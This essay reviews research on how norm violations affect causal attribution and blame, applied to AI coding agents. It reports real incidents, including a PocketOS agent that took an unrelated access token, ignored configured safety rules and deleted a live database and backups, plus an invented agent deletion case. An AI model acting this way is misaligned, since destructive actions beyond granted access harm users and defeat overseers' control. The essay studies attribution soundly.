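# How departures from expected behaviour shape blame and causal attribution for AI agents

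## What it means to name a cause, to blame, and to break a norm

Causal attribution is the everyday practice of saying what caused an event, and blame is the judgment that someone deserves criticism for a bad one. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the two together for decades, mostly using stories about people. They have found that people tend to see someone who breaks a rule or does something unusual as more of a cause than someone who behaves as expected. The same questions now arise for AI agents, AI systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Other parties build these agents, configure them and give them tasks, so when something goes wrong there is nearly always more than one candidate for cause or blame.

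In an invented case, a small company that sells booking software uses an AI coding agent for routine tasks. While clearing out old test files, the agent issues a command that deletes the company's live customer database. The command works only because an engineer gave the agent's account permission, months earlier, to delete anything on the company's servers and never withdrew it. The data would have survived if either the agent had not issued the command or the engineer had withdrawn the permission.

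### Four questions about one loss

People arguing over a case like this easily confuse four questions: what the loss depended on, which factor to call the cause, whom to blame, and who must pay.

Dependence is the simplest of them. The usual test is whether the loss would have occurred but for a given factor. This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but-for" test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The agent's command and the engineer's permission both pass it, but so do many other factors, such as electricity reaching the servers and somebody having founded the company. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives the example of sending an email, which depended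 on the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion as much as on the author pressing "send". Bebb and Beebee call a concept of causation "egalitarian" if it counts all such factors equally as causes.

When people explain an accident, they almost always pick one or a few of the contributing factors and call those the cause, a habit known as causal selection. In the standard example, people say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition, although the fire needed both. Many philosophers have treated this habit as a distraction. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) quote John Stuart Mill, who thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis, who had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

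Hitchcock and Knobe think the concept of a cause is worth having because it discriminates among factors. Someone who knew everything about what depended on what could already predict outcomes and answer any what-if question, so a further notion of "the cause" would be useful only if it served another purpose. They propose that it helps people pick out what is worth changing. In their example, a student who has just got an F would have avoided it if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the one about drinking is useful to her. Bebb and Beebee counter that the neutral notion is useful too, since a court may want to establish what harm a defendant's negligence did before it decides whether the defendant is culpable. An investigator of the lost database would have the same reason to list the factors before anyone argued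 over which to single out.

A dispute of this kind followed an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and re-create a software environment. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same fault could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. If the agent did delete the environment and the misconfigured access allowed it to, the outage depended on both, and the dispute is only about which to call the cause. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, so it changed what it had named as the cause, much as Hitchcock and Knobe would expect. Amazon also makes Kiro, which gave it another reason to prefer this explanation.

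Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in the firm's test environment when it ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. The cloud provider's system did not ask for confirmation, though the provider later restored the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, faulted the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards, and declined to put the deletion down to one bad agent.

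Blaming something goes further than calling it a cause. Someone might agree that the agent's command caused the loss and still blame only the engineer, because they think software can't be blamed. Who must pay is a legal question, and its answer need not follow from the answers to the other three. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the law often makes people responsible for harm that others caused, and that only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility. The agent therefore won't have to pay, however people judge it. Those who might are the developer, who built the model; the operator, who deployed it in a product; the user, who gave it the task; and, in the invented case, the engineer and the company that employs them.

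### When both factors are needed, and when one is enough

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. A sufficient cause is enough to bring the outcome about, given the ordinary background. In the database case, the command and the permission were each necessary but neither was sufficient. This is a joint cause structure, in which the outcome occurs only if both factors are present. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, use the example of Suzy, who gets into medical school only if she passes both physiology and anatomy. If passing either subject were enough, her admission would have an either-cause structure.

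Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, express the difference between joint cause and either-cause structures numerically. Each factor and the outcome are scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. In a joint cause structure, the outcome's score is the lower of the two factors' scores, so the outcome occurs only when both factors are present. In an either-cause structure, it is the higher of the two, so one factor is enough.

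A small change turns the database case into an either-cause case. Suppose that the agent has the permission as a matter of course, and that the engineer's contribution is a faulty clean-up script set to wipe the same database at the same minute. Both commands arrive together, and either alone would have emptied the database. The but-for test seems to imply that neither caused the loss, since removing just one of them would not have saved the data. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) recommends the test as a rule of thumb but warns that anyone who treats it as a hard and fast rule will eventually run into trouble, and this is a standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts instead hold both parties liable when each culpably did enough to produce the harm.

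Timing also matters. If the script was due to run an hour after the agent's command, there would have been nothing left for it to delete. Philosophers call this preemption. Hitchcock and Knobe give an example in which Assassin poisons a drink while Backup stands ready to poison it if Assassin does not. The victim would have died whatever Assassin did, but Assassin caused the death and Backup did not. Preemption resembles an either-cause case, except that only one of the two factors produced the outcome. So even if the outcome would have happened anyway, the agent's action may still have caused it.

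The norm effect is the tendency to judge a factor more causal when it departs from a norm. The claim concerns joint cause stories, where every factor was needed for the outcome. A result from one of these stories does not automatically apply to a story in which the agent alone, or the script alone, would have been enough.

### Three kinds of norm

A norm can be statistical or prescriptive. A statistical norm is what usually happens or what people usually do, such as the normal temperature for the time of year. A prescriptive norm is what ought to be done according to morality, the law, an institution's rules or an instruction. The two can diverge. Icard and colleagues observe that a person may think the police ought to respect certain rights of defendants while believing that they generally don't. Norms of proper functioning are prescriptive norms about how artifacts and organs are supposed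 to work. A thermostat that sticks at 30 degrees violates a norm of this kind, but it has done nothing morally wrong.

An AI agent takes instructions and works under a company's rules, as an employee does, but it can also fail to work as designed, as a thermostat can. The same deletion could therefore depart from an instruction, a company rule or the agent's design, and a study can vary these norms one at a time.

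Suppose the agent had always copied files to an archive before deleting them, although no rule or instruction required this and its design allowed either method. If it then deleted files without copying them, it would break only a statistical norm.

Suppose a company forbids anyone to delete data from its live servers without a colleague's approval, but nobody configured its AI agent to follow this policy. Staff ignore the policy daily, and the agent has always deleted data without approval. The agent also works as its developer designed it to. Its deletions are therefore neither unusual nor a malfunction, but they break a prescriptive norm, in this case an institution's rule.

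An agent can breach only the norm of proper functioning. Suppose the agent is designed to check whether a folder holds test data or live data, but since a faulty update the check has passed every folder. No policy or instruction mentions the check, so the agent has broken no rule, and the failure is now routine, so the agent has done nothing unusual.

Actual incidents are seldom this clear-cut. According to Live Science, Crane had put explicit safety rules into the PocketOS project's configuration, so by his account the deletion went against instructions. He also cited earlier reports of the same tool ignoring users' rules and changing files it was not supposed to touch. If he is right, the agent broke a prescriptive norm, but doing so was not very unusual for it.

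Whether something counts as unusual depends on what it is compared with. Bebb and Beebee retell a philosophers' story in which scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen rare, watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Presumably, forest rangers on Earth would say that lightning caused the fire, and the Venusians would say that oxygen did. The right comparison for an AI agent is far from obvious. Deleting without asking might be rare for this particular agent, common among coding agents in general and almost unheard of among human engineers.

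People may not keep these norms separate. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people use each as a rough guide to the other, since they expect others to choose what is best and assume that an option many choose cannot be very bad. On this view, the result is a single overall sense of how normal an event is. Hitchcock and Knobe had people and familiar objects in mind. For a new kind of agent, whose habits most observers have had little chance to learn, inferring what it usually does from what it ought to do could be much less reliable.

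### What people consider before they blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) begins by distinguishing blame from anger and from judgments of wrongness. People can be angry about bad weather, but blame must be directed at someone. A judgment of wrongness is about an act, and people can make one without giving reasons. When people blame someone, they are expected to give reasons, so others would not accept a claim that an engineer deserved blame from a person who couldn't say why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later article on the same theory, attributes this expectation to the burdens that blaming places on the critic and the community as well as on the person at fault.

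On their account, a judgment of blame begins when an observer notices that an event violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may be upset but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, people consider the agent's reasons, which may justify it, as self-defence does, or make it worse, as revenge does. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and whether it had the capacity to foresee and stop it. People tend to consider obligation first because knowing someone's role is often enough to settle it, while judging capacity requires facts about what the person knew and what tools they had.

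The engineer in the database case fits this scheme easily. They did not mean to lose the data. If managing access rights was part of their job, they clearly had an obligation, and they could have withdrawn the permission in a minute. The remaining question is whether they could have foreseen that an agent tidying up test files would reach the live database.

The agent's deletion is harder to classify as intentional or unintentional. The agent chose the command as a step in its task, so the deletion was deliberate in a limited sense, but it may have mistaken the live database for test data. An observer who thinks it meant to delete live data will look for a reason. An observer who thinks it made a mistake will ask whether it should have checked, and whether it could have. Both observers assume that the agent is an appropriate target for blame. Malle and colleagues require that the violated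 norm apply to the agent because of its role or identity, and that the agent be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. They give infants and people with certain illnesses as examples of agents who don't qualify. A coding agent that reads a rule in its instructions and usually follows it appears, from the outside, to meet much of this condition. Whether ordinary people think it does is an empirical question.

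When developers, users and even victims have contributed to an outcome alongside an AI agent, it can be so unclear who is at fault that nobody takes the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) discusses it.

In the theory, causation comes early on the path, and even a modest causal contribution is enough to make people consider intention. But the order of the steps is open to dispute. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues in reply to Malle and colleagues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other over several rounds. If so, a person who already blames the engineer may call the permission "the cause" because of that blame, and their answer to a question about causes would be partly an answer about blame.

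People are more inclined to call someone the cause of a bad outcome, and to blame them, when that person has broken a norm. The question is whether the same is true of AI agents. If so, it also matters which norms have this effect and how the effect changes the blame people place on the humans involved.

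## Experiments on norm violation and causal judgment

Most of the evidence for the norm effect comes from experiments using short written stories. Participants read how two people or events together produced an outcome, then rate how strongly they agree that one of them caused it. Researchers vary one detail, such as whether a rule forbade what a character did, and see whether the ratings change. The classic experiments concern office workers, dice, balls and paddles. None includes an AI agent, so applying their findings to AI agents is an extrapolation.

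### The missing pens

Knobe and Fraser published the best-known of these stories in 2008, and Hitchcock and Knobe retell it in *Cause and Norm*. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, although the receptionist keeps emailing the professors about the rule. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

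Each participant rated one of two statements, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Although the problem needed both of them, people on average agreed that the professor caused it and disagreed that the assistant did. Participants asked about the assistant could have agreed without absolving the professor, because they rated only that statement.

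In the story both groups usually take pens, so the professor did nothing unusual. But professors and assistants differ in more than their right to free pens, and people might simply expect more of professors. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) addressed this by changing the rule. In their version, as Icard and colleagues describe it, both groups are allowed to take pens and usually do, and the receptionist's emails remind everyone that this is fine. Participants given this version were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. His action and its result are the same in both versions, so the rule most likely explains the difference.

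Roxborough and Cumby (2009) tested a case in which the rule and custom conflict. In their version, assistants may take pens but never do, while professors may not but always do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and Icard and colleagues report that participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. The rule affected judgments more than custom did in this story, but custom may also have had some effect, since the design shows only which was stronger.

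Causal judgments also seem to depend on which norms the observer accepts. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) asked about abortion and euthanasia and found that people with opposing moral views made opposing causal judgments about those who carried out the acts. If this extends to AI agents, two people who disagree about whether a coding agent should ask before deleting files might also disagree about what caused a loss, even if they agree on exactly how it happened.

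### Unusual acts that break no rule

A study by Kahneman and Tversky (1982), which Hitchcock and Knobe also describe, concerns acts that are merely unusual. In the study's scenario, a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light and kills Mr Jones on his way home from work. In one version, Jones had left early to run errands and driven his normal route. In the other, he had left his normal route to enjoy the view along a lake. Participants then completed the thought "if only" on behalf of his family and friends. Those who read that he left early tended to wish he had left at his regular time, while those who read about the lake tended to wish he had taken his regular route.

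Driving home by a lake is not wrong, so the departure from routine was enough to draw people's attention. But the participants completed a wish and did not rate causes, and few of them would probably have said that the scenic route, rather than the truck, killed Mr Jones. The study is therefore better evidence about which alternatives come to mind than about causal judgment.

Icard and colleagues suggest that people do not usually call oxygen the cause of a fire because the air always contains it. In their reversed example, people strike matches all the time and a fire starts only on the very rare occasions when oxygen is present. Oxygen should then seem much more like the cause. This argument relies on the reader sharing the intuition, so it needs ratings from ordinary people to back it up.

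### How one party's violation affects the other

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court decided that the seller could not count as the cause of the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. The seller's conduct would have been the same however carefully they had hidden the powder.

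Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) argue in *Causal superseding* that ordinary people reason in the same way. In one of their stories, a motion detector goes off whenever two people are in a room. Suzy and Billy walk in together and set it off. Participants rated Suzy as significantly less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be in the room than when he was supposed to be there, although nothing about Suzy had changed.

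The same pattern appeared in a game of chance. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice add up to more than a certain number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. If the total had to be more than 2, he was almost certain to roll high enough, since only a double one would have failed. If it had to be more than 11, he needed a double six, which has a 1 in 36 chance. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the roll he needed was improbable.

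People play down the coin's part in winning the game as they do Suzy's part, even though a coin needs no excuse and winning is not a bad outcome that anyone could be blamed for. A wish to excuse Suzy therefore can't explain both results. Kominsky and colleagues also argue against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causality, so that giving Billy more means giving Suzy less. They point to earlier studies in which people held each of several necessary causes fully responsible, which would be impossible with a fixed total.

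The effect also depends on the causal structure. When the detector needs only one person in the room, participants rate Suzy's causal role the same whether or not Billy should have been there. When Alex needs either heads or a high roll, the odds of a high roll don't affect the causal rating of the coin flip. Kominsky and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that Suzy would have set off the detector whatever Billy did, so his breach of the rule has no bearing on whether her action was enough.

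If people judge AI agents in the same way, either side in a dispute about an accident could make its own part look smaller by showing that the other side broke a rule, even though this reveals nothing new about its own conduct. Amazon attributed its outage to a user's misconfigured access controls, and readers who accepted this may have come to see the coding agent as less of a cause. A company that deployed an agent could instead stress that the agent had ignored its instructions.

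### When either factor was enough

Kominsky and colleagues had asked about the person whose conduct stayed the same. Icard and colleagues used similar stories but asked about the person who did or did not break the norm. They had predicted from a formula for causal strength that the norm effect should reverse when either person's action alone is enough to produce the outcome, so that people judge the violator less of a cause than someone who behaved normally.

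The researchers recruited 480 people online for each of two experiments. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated, from 1 to 7, a statement that one character or event had caused the outcome. The first experiment concerned prescriptive norms. Suzy always behaved properly, while Billy, depending on the version, might ignore a signal and help bring down a bridge, steal from a friend, enter a room when he shouldn't, or breach company policy, which led to information disappearing from a network. The second experiment used new stories in which one of the causes was either likely or unlikely. After excluding people who misremembered the story, the researchers had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

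| Causal structure and type of norm | Average rating, norm broken | Average rating, norm kept |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cause, prescriptive norm | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Joint cause, statistical norm | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either cause, prescriptive norm | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Either cause, statistical norm | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The ratings reversed as predicted for both types of norm. In joint-cause stories, breaking a rule added more than two points to Billy's rating, while improbability added one. The two experiments used different stories, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Roxborough and Cumby's finding that the rule mattered more than the custom. In either-cause stories, violating either type of norm lowered the rating by a little less than a point.

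The reversal is hard to explain if the ratings merely express blame, because the character who did wrong received the lower rating. However, breaking a rule raised the ratings least in the one joint-cause story with a good outcome, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

The reversal implies that, in the version of the database case with the faulty script, people should see the AI agent as less of a cause if it broke a rule than if it did what it was supposed to do. Such coincidences must be rare, though. The deletions reported at Amazon and PocketOS look like joint cause cases, where breaking a rule should raise the agent's causal rating.

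### Order, and outcomes still to come

The causes of a real accident seldom occur at the same time. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) studied how people judge causation when one person acts before another. In their scenario, Alice and Zoe work in different rooms of the same company. Nobody knows it, but whenever two people are logged in to the central computer at once, it sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. The researchers varied who logged in first, whether the result was neutral, good or bad, and whether Zoe was breaking a rule. They asked 1,283 people who caused the result, with the options Alice, Zoe, both, neither and not sure.

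When the two women logged in at the same moment and nobody broke a rule, 81.5 per cent of participants answered "both". When one logged in after the other, only 39.5 per cent answered "both", and 43.9 per cent named the woman who logged in second.

Breaking a rule had a much larger effect. In some versions, company policy let only Alice log in during the morning, so that someone was always free to answer the phone. When Zoe broke this policy by logging in at the same time as Alice, 80.4 per cent of participants said that Zoe alone had caused the email, although the policy had nothing to do with emails. Even when Zoe logged in first and Alice joined her half an hour later, 62.7 per cent still named only Zoe and 14.7 per cent only Alice. Reuter and colleagues admit that participants may have assumed that Zoe seldom logged in during the morning, which would make her action seem unusual as well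 as forbidden.

An AI agent that was breaking some unrelated rule when data disappeared, perhaps by running outside its permitted hours, might be judged in the same way. The order effect is harder to apply to the database case because Alice and Zoe act independently, whereas the engineer made the agent's later command possible by leaving its permission in place. Reuter and colleagues cite research by McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) on chains in which an earlier event creates the opportunity for a later one. People named both events as causes if both were human actions, but only the later one if both were physical, as when a forest fire allows a gust of wind to spread smoke. The database case fits neither type of chain well because it combines a human action with an AI agent's.

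In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) asked about future outcomes, whereas all of the questions above concern past events. Participants watched short videos in which two balls collide and one rolls towards a forked tube, with a goal beyond one of its exits. A paddle can block the way. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there: the collision, the paddle's movement or failure to move, the shape of the tube, or something else.

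Before each video, the researchers announced a norm, for example that the balls were not supposed to collide. In the first experiment, with 275 participants, people more often chose whichever event broke the norm. A breach multiplied the odds of choosing an event by about 14 in one video but by less than 3 in another. In a second experiment, with 359 people, the effect was again weaker in the videos where the paddle moved after the collision. A third, with 365 people, varied the order of events. Participants also favoured the more recent event, much as Reuter and colleagues had found with Alice and Zoe.

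A fourth experiment, with 211 participants, replaced the announced norm with a statistical one. People first watched five videos in which the balls never collided, or five in which the paddle always moved to block the tube. In the final video the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, and participants tended to pick as the cause whichever event departed from the pattern they had seen. The researchers also told half the participants that the balls were physical objects and the other half that people were controlling the balls, which had faces in the second group's videos. Those who saw the faces were more likely to say that one ball hit the other intentionally, but the researchers found no difference in what the two groups chose as the cause.

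That result gives some reason to expect a norm effect for AI agents, whether people see them as mechanisms or as something more like persons. But when Henne and colleagues took into account how responsible participants considered the ball, the effect of the norm was no longer statistically significant. They note that "responsible" is ambiguous, since calling a ball responsible may mean only that it was the cause.

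### Blame

Reuter and colleagues asked another 739 people to rate Alice's and Zoe's logins from −3 (very blameworthy) to 3 (very praiseworthy). People blamed Zoe for breaking the policy even when the only result was an empty email. She averaged −2.00, while Alice, who had followed the policy, averaged 1.43. When neither had broken a rule, both scored close to zero, even in a version where the computer deleted emails containing important customer information.

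The lost emails did affect answers about causes. When both women logged in together and neither broke a rule, 11.1 per cent of people said that neither had caused the empty email, while 43.2 per cent said that neither had caused the loss of customer information, even though both outcomes depended on the two women in the same way. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling to hold someone responsible for harm she neither intended nor foresaw, and that this affects their answers about causes. If so, many people might say that an AI agent, its operator and its user did not cause an accident in which all three behaved as expected.

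Both rules and how often people do something affect blame. *The Shape of Blame* (Bostyn and Knobe, 2020) examines behaviour that can be praiseworthy or blameworthy by degrees. For example, people praise a quick reply to an email, blame a late one, and do neither at some neutral point in between. A graph of these judgments against reply time would form a curve, and Bostyn and Knobe asked how information about what most people do affects its shape and neutral point.

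Bostyn and Knobe's seven studies supported what they call the asymmetric frequency hypothesis. People tend not to see frequent behaviour as blameworthy, so if late replies become common, a late reply attracts less blame. Frequency does not reduce praise in the same way, so a prompt reply still earns praise when everyone replies promptly. Bostyn and Knobe compare this with changing attitudes to homosexuality. As people learned how common it was, hostility gave way to acceptance, but those who already admired loving gay relationships did not become indifferent to them. The comparison is suggestive at best, because much else changed over the same period.

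Bostyn and Knobe deny that people would praise a good act less if they learned that it was common. Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, give some reason to doubt this. They argue that an engineer who saves a life seems to go beyond the call of duty in a way that a physician doesn't, and suggest that praise may depend on how common a good act appears to be. In one study, on tipping, participants in a condition involving praise estimated that 26 per cent of people in the country tipped at least 15 per cent, against 51 per cent in the control condition. This shows that people infer from praise that an act is rare, but not that they would praise it less if they learned that it was common.

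Learning that a behaviour is common may also lower blame by changing what people think is right. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 2,671 participants were told that various behaviours were common or uncommon, and adjusted their views about what people ought to do accordingly. Someone who learns that coding agents routinely delete files without asking might therefore blame an agent less for doing so, partly because the practice now seems acceptable.

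When the harm requires both causes, a common harmful act should receive less blame and a lower causal rating than a rare one. When either cause is enough to produce the harm, the common act should still receive less blame, but a higher causal rating.

### Doubts about the role of unusualness

The evidence that rarity raises causal ratings is less secure than the evidence about rules. In *Two Types of Typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) argue that researchers had conflated two kinds of statistical norm. An act can be unusual for the person who does it or unusual in the population that person belongs to. Readers of the pen story learn that professors usually take pens, but not whether Professor Smith usually does. Sytsma and colleagues think that calling someone a cause is close to calling them responsible, so their predictions about the two kinds of information differed from those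 of the prevailing view. They tested these predictions on the pen story and concluded that the prevailing view was "badly mistaken".

The distinction matters for AI agents too, because an act that is rare for one agent may be common among others of its kind. Roxborough and Cumby told participants only what assistants and professors did as groups, so their result doesn't show how much weight people would give a rule compared with an individual's own habit.

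Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, looked at an individual's habits and knowledge. In their animated story, Tom and Ben park in the two central spaces of a market place. A delivery truck comes on Fridays and can't deliver if both spaces are full. Tom has parked there every day that week, while Ben has either done the same or parked there only on the Friday. In some versions, a sign warns that the truck might need a space on Fridays but doesn't forbid parking.

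With the sign in place, participants gave Ben a higher causal rating than Tom when Friday was his only visit (6.07 against 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 10). Without the sign, there was no significant difference. Kirfel and Lagnado suggest that the apparent effect of rarity may partly be due to foresight. A man who parks there once, knowing that the other space is always taken, can easily foresee that he will block the truck. The story did not specify whether Ben knew about Tom's habits, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

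In a second experiment, the truck had no fixed day and came on average either once in four weeks or once in nine days. Kirfel and Lagnado analysed answers from 735 people, compared with 453 in the first experiment, and found no effect of how often Ben parked. If this holds more widely, it is a serious limitation, because an AI agent's unusual command will often lead to harm only if something else also happens. In those cases, the command's rarity might make little difference to whether people call it the cause.

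Foresight can't fully explain the norm effect, because nobody at Alice and Zoe's company knew what two simultaneous logins would do, and Zoe's breach of policy still had a very large effect. Knowledge of the norm also seems to matter. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) adapted earlier experiments so that the characters either knew or did not know they were violating a norm, and found that the impact of the violation depended largely on their knowing. Participants were also less likely to consider alternatives to a character's action if the character had acted in ignorance.

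Henne and colleagues found a norm effect even for balls and paddles, which have no knowledge at all. Ignorance may therefore reduce the effect only for those whom people regard as capable of knowing better. If a coding agent breaks a company policy that was missing from its instructions, people might judge it less of a cause because it didn't know the policy, as they would a new employee. Or its ignorance might make no difference, as with the paddle.

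## How thinking about alternatives could produce the effect

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe trace the norm effect to how people imagine events going differently. Any event could have gone differently in countless ways, but people consider very few of them. Suppose a journal reviewer hates the word "and" and rejects a paper for using it more than three times on a page. The writers will immediately think that an ordinary reviewer might have accepted it. They won't wonder what would have happened if the reviewer had written a catchy pop song about the paper.

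### From an abnormal event to a cause

On this account, people notice that an event was abnormal, because it was rare or broke a rule, and imagine something more normal in its place. If the outcome doesn't happen in the imagined version, they call the event a cause. In the database case, people see that the agent deleted live data and imagine it deleting only test files, so that the live data survives. The data would also survive if they imagined that the engineer's permission had been removed. But if old permissions normally stay in place at the company, people may never imagine that.

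How normal an act is depends partly on what it is compared with. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that even if professors and assistants both rarely took pens, the assistant's act would still be more normal than the professor's, and people would not imagine it going differently. A mildly irregular act by an AI agent might therefore look like the cause if everything else that day was routine.

There is good evidence that people tend to imagine normal alternatives. Besides Kahneman and Tversky's "if only" study, Hitchcock and Knobe cite an unpublished experiment by Read, who described a card game and asked people how the outcome could have been different. People were much more likely to imagine a stronger losing hand than a weaker winning one. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people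 consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

The account needs both halves of that finding because likelihood alone would not explain why rules matter. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, give the example of police who ought to respect defendants' rights but generally don't. Someone who sees officers ignore those rights may well picture them respecting the rights, because that is what they should have done. Icard and Knobe also cite McCloy and Byrne (2000), who found that people asked to suggest an alternative tended to offer good ones.

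The other premise is that people check whether the outcome would still have occurred. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, predicts judgments about colliding objects by comparing what happened with what would have happened. But a simple check of this kind can't fully explain causal judgments. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses a case of preemption in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock broke the bottle, although Billy's would have broken it anyway. Woodward expects this judgment to stay the same however often each of them throws rocks, and cites forthcoming experiments by Cheng and colleagues that found no effect of frequency in such cases. The norm effect thus seems to arise when people choose among factors that all contributed. If the faulty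 clean-up script ran an hour after the agent had emptied the database, its faults should not make it a cause of the loss.

### Whether the habit is useful

Hitchcock and Knobe propose that naming causes helps people find what is worth changing. In support, they argue that abnormal factors tend to be good targets for change. They don't claim that people consciously look for the best remedy, or that the habit evolved for this purpose.

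Their reasons vary with the kind of norm. Keeping papers away from the eccentric reviewer would also help future papers, whereas removing every "and" would have helped only this one. With moral norms, a remedy can either correct something bad or make something good worse. Stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking a pen would have solved the receptionist's problem, but stopping the assistant would penalise someone who did nothing wrong.

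They illustrate norms of proper functioning with a factory where oiling the machines is Lauren's job, not Jane's. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but she has her own work and would have had to keep checking whether Lauren had done it. In an earlier study by Knobe, people's agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown averaged 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

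Woodward points out that the argument about frequency is weak when the goal is prevention. If a fire needs both dry leaves and a lit match, removing either will prevent it, so the rarity of matches gives no reason to remove the match rather than the leaves. Rarity matters to someone who wants to start a fire, because the leaves will probably be there already and only the match needs adding. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg reply that the rare factor is still never the worse target, since intervening on it is better for producing the outcome and equally good for preventing it. This is a modest defence for accidents, because after an accident people want to prevent another. The arguments from moral norms and proper functioning hold up better because they concern the side effects of a remedy.

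How easily a factor can be changed also matters. Lightning is rare, but nobody can do much about it. Woodward also describes a patient whose malnutrition would make any of a large number of infections fatal. A doctor would probably name the particular infection as the cause of death, and the formula below would give the same answer, because each infection is rarer than malnutrition. Yet feeding the patient would protect against all of them.

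Like malnutrition, the engineer's permission created a general vulnerability. It exposed the database to stray commands from this agent or any other program using the same account, and many of those commands could have done the same damage. People may name the agent's unusual deletion as the cause even when withdrawing the permission would be the better remedy.

### A formula for causal strength

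Icard and colleagues turned the general idea into a formula. They suppose that people imagine a few alternatives more or less at random, and that normal ones come to mind more often. Let C be the factor being judged, A the other factor and E the outcome. P(C) is the chance that C is present when a person imagines how things might have gone, and P(A) is the same for A. These values reflect overall normality, so a common act can have a low P if a rule forbids it.

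What people check depends on what they have imagined. If they imagine C absent, they leave everything else as it actually was and ask whether E would have failed to occur. N, for necessity, is the chance that it would have failed. If they imagine C present, they let the other factors vary and ask whether E would still have occurred. S, for sufficiency, is the chance that it would. Causal strength is the average result of these checks:

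strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × N + P(C) × S

In a joint cause structure, E never occurs without C, so N is 1. C brings about E only if A is there too, so S equals P(A). The formula becomes 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A), or more compactly:

strength of C = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A))

In an either-cause structure, A would have produced E without C, so N is 0. C is always enough to produce E, so S is 1. The strength of C is therefore P(C).

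These two results match the patterns in the pen, motion detector and dice experiments. In the either-cause case, the norm effect reverses because a higher P(C) raises the score, and the other party's conduct makes no difference because the score no longer depends on P(A). Woodward offers another explanation of the either-cause result, which he credits to Patricia Cheng. People may answer as if they didn't know which cause had been present and guess the more common one, as a doctor might when two diseases produce the same symptoms.

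Applying the joint-cause formula to the database requires a normality value for each act. In the table, an act that breaks a rule has a value of 0.1 and a normal act has a value of 0.8.

| Normality of the deletion | Normality of the permission | Agent's score | Engineer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 |

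For the agent in the top row, the calculation is 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.98. For the engineer it is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.28.

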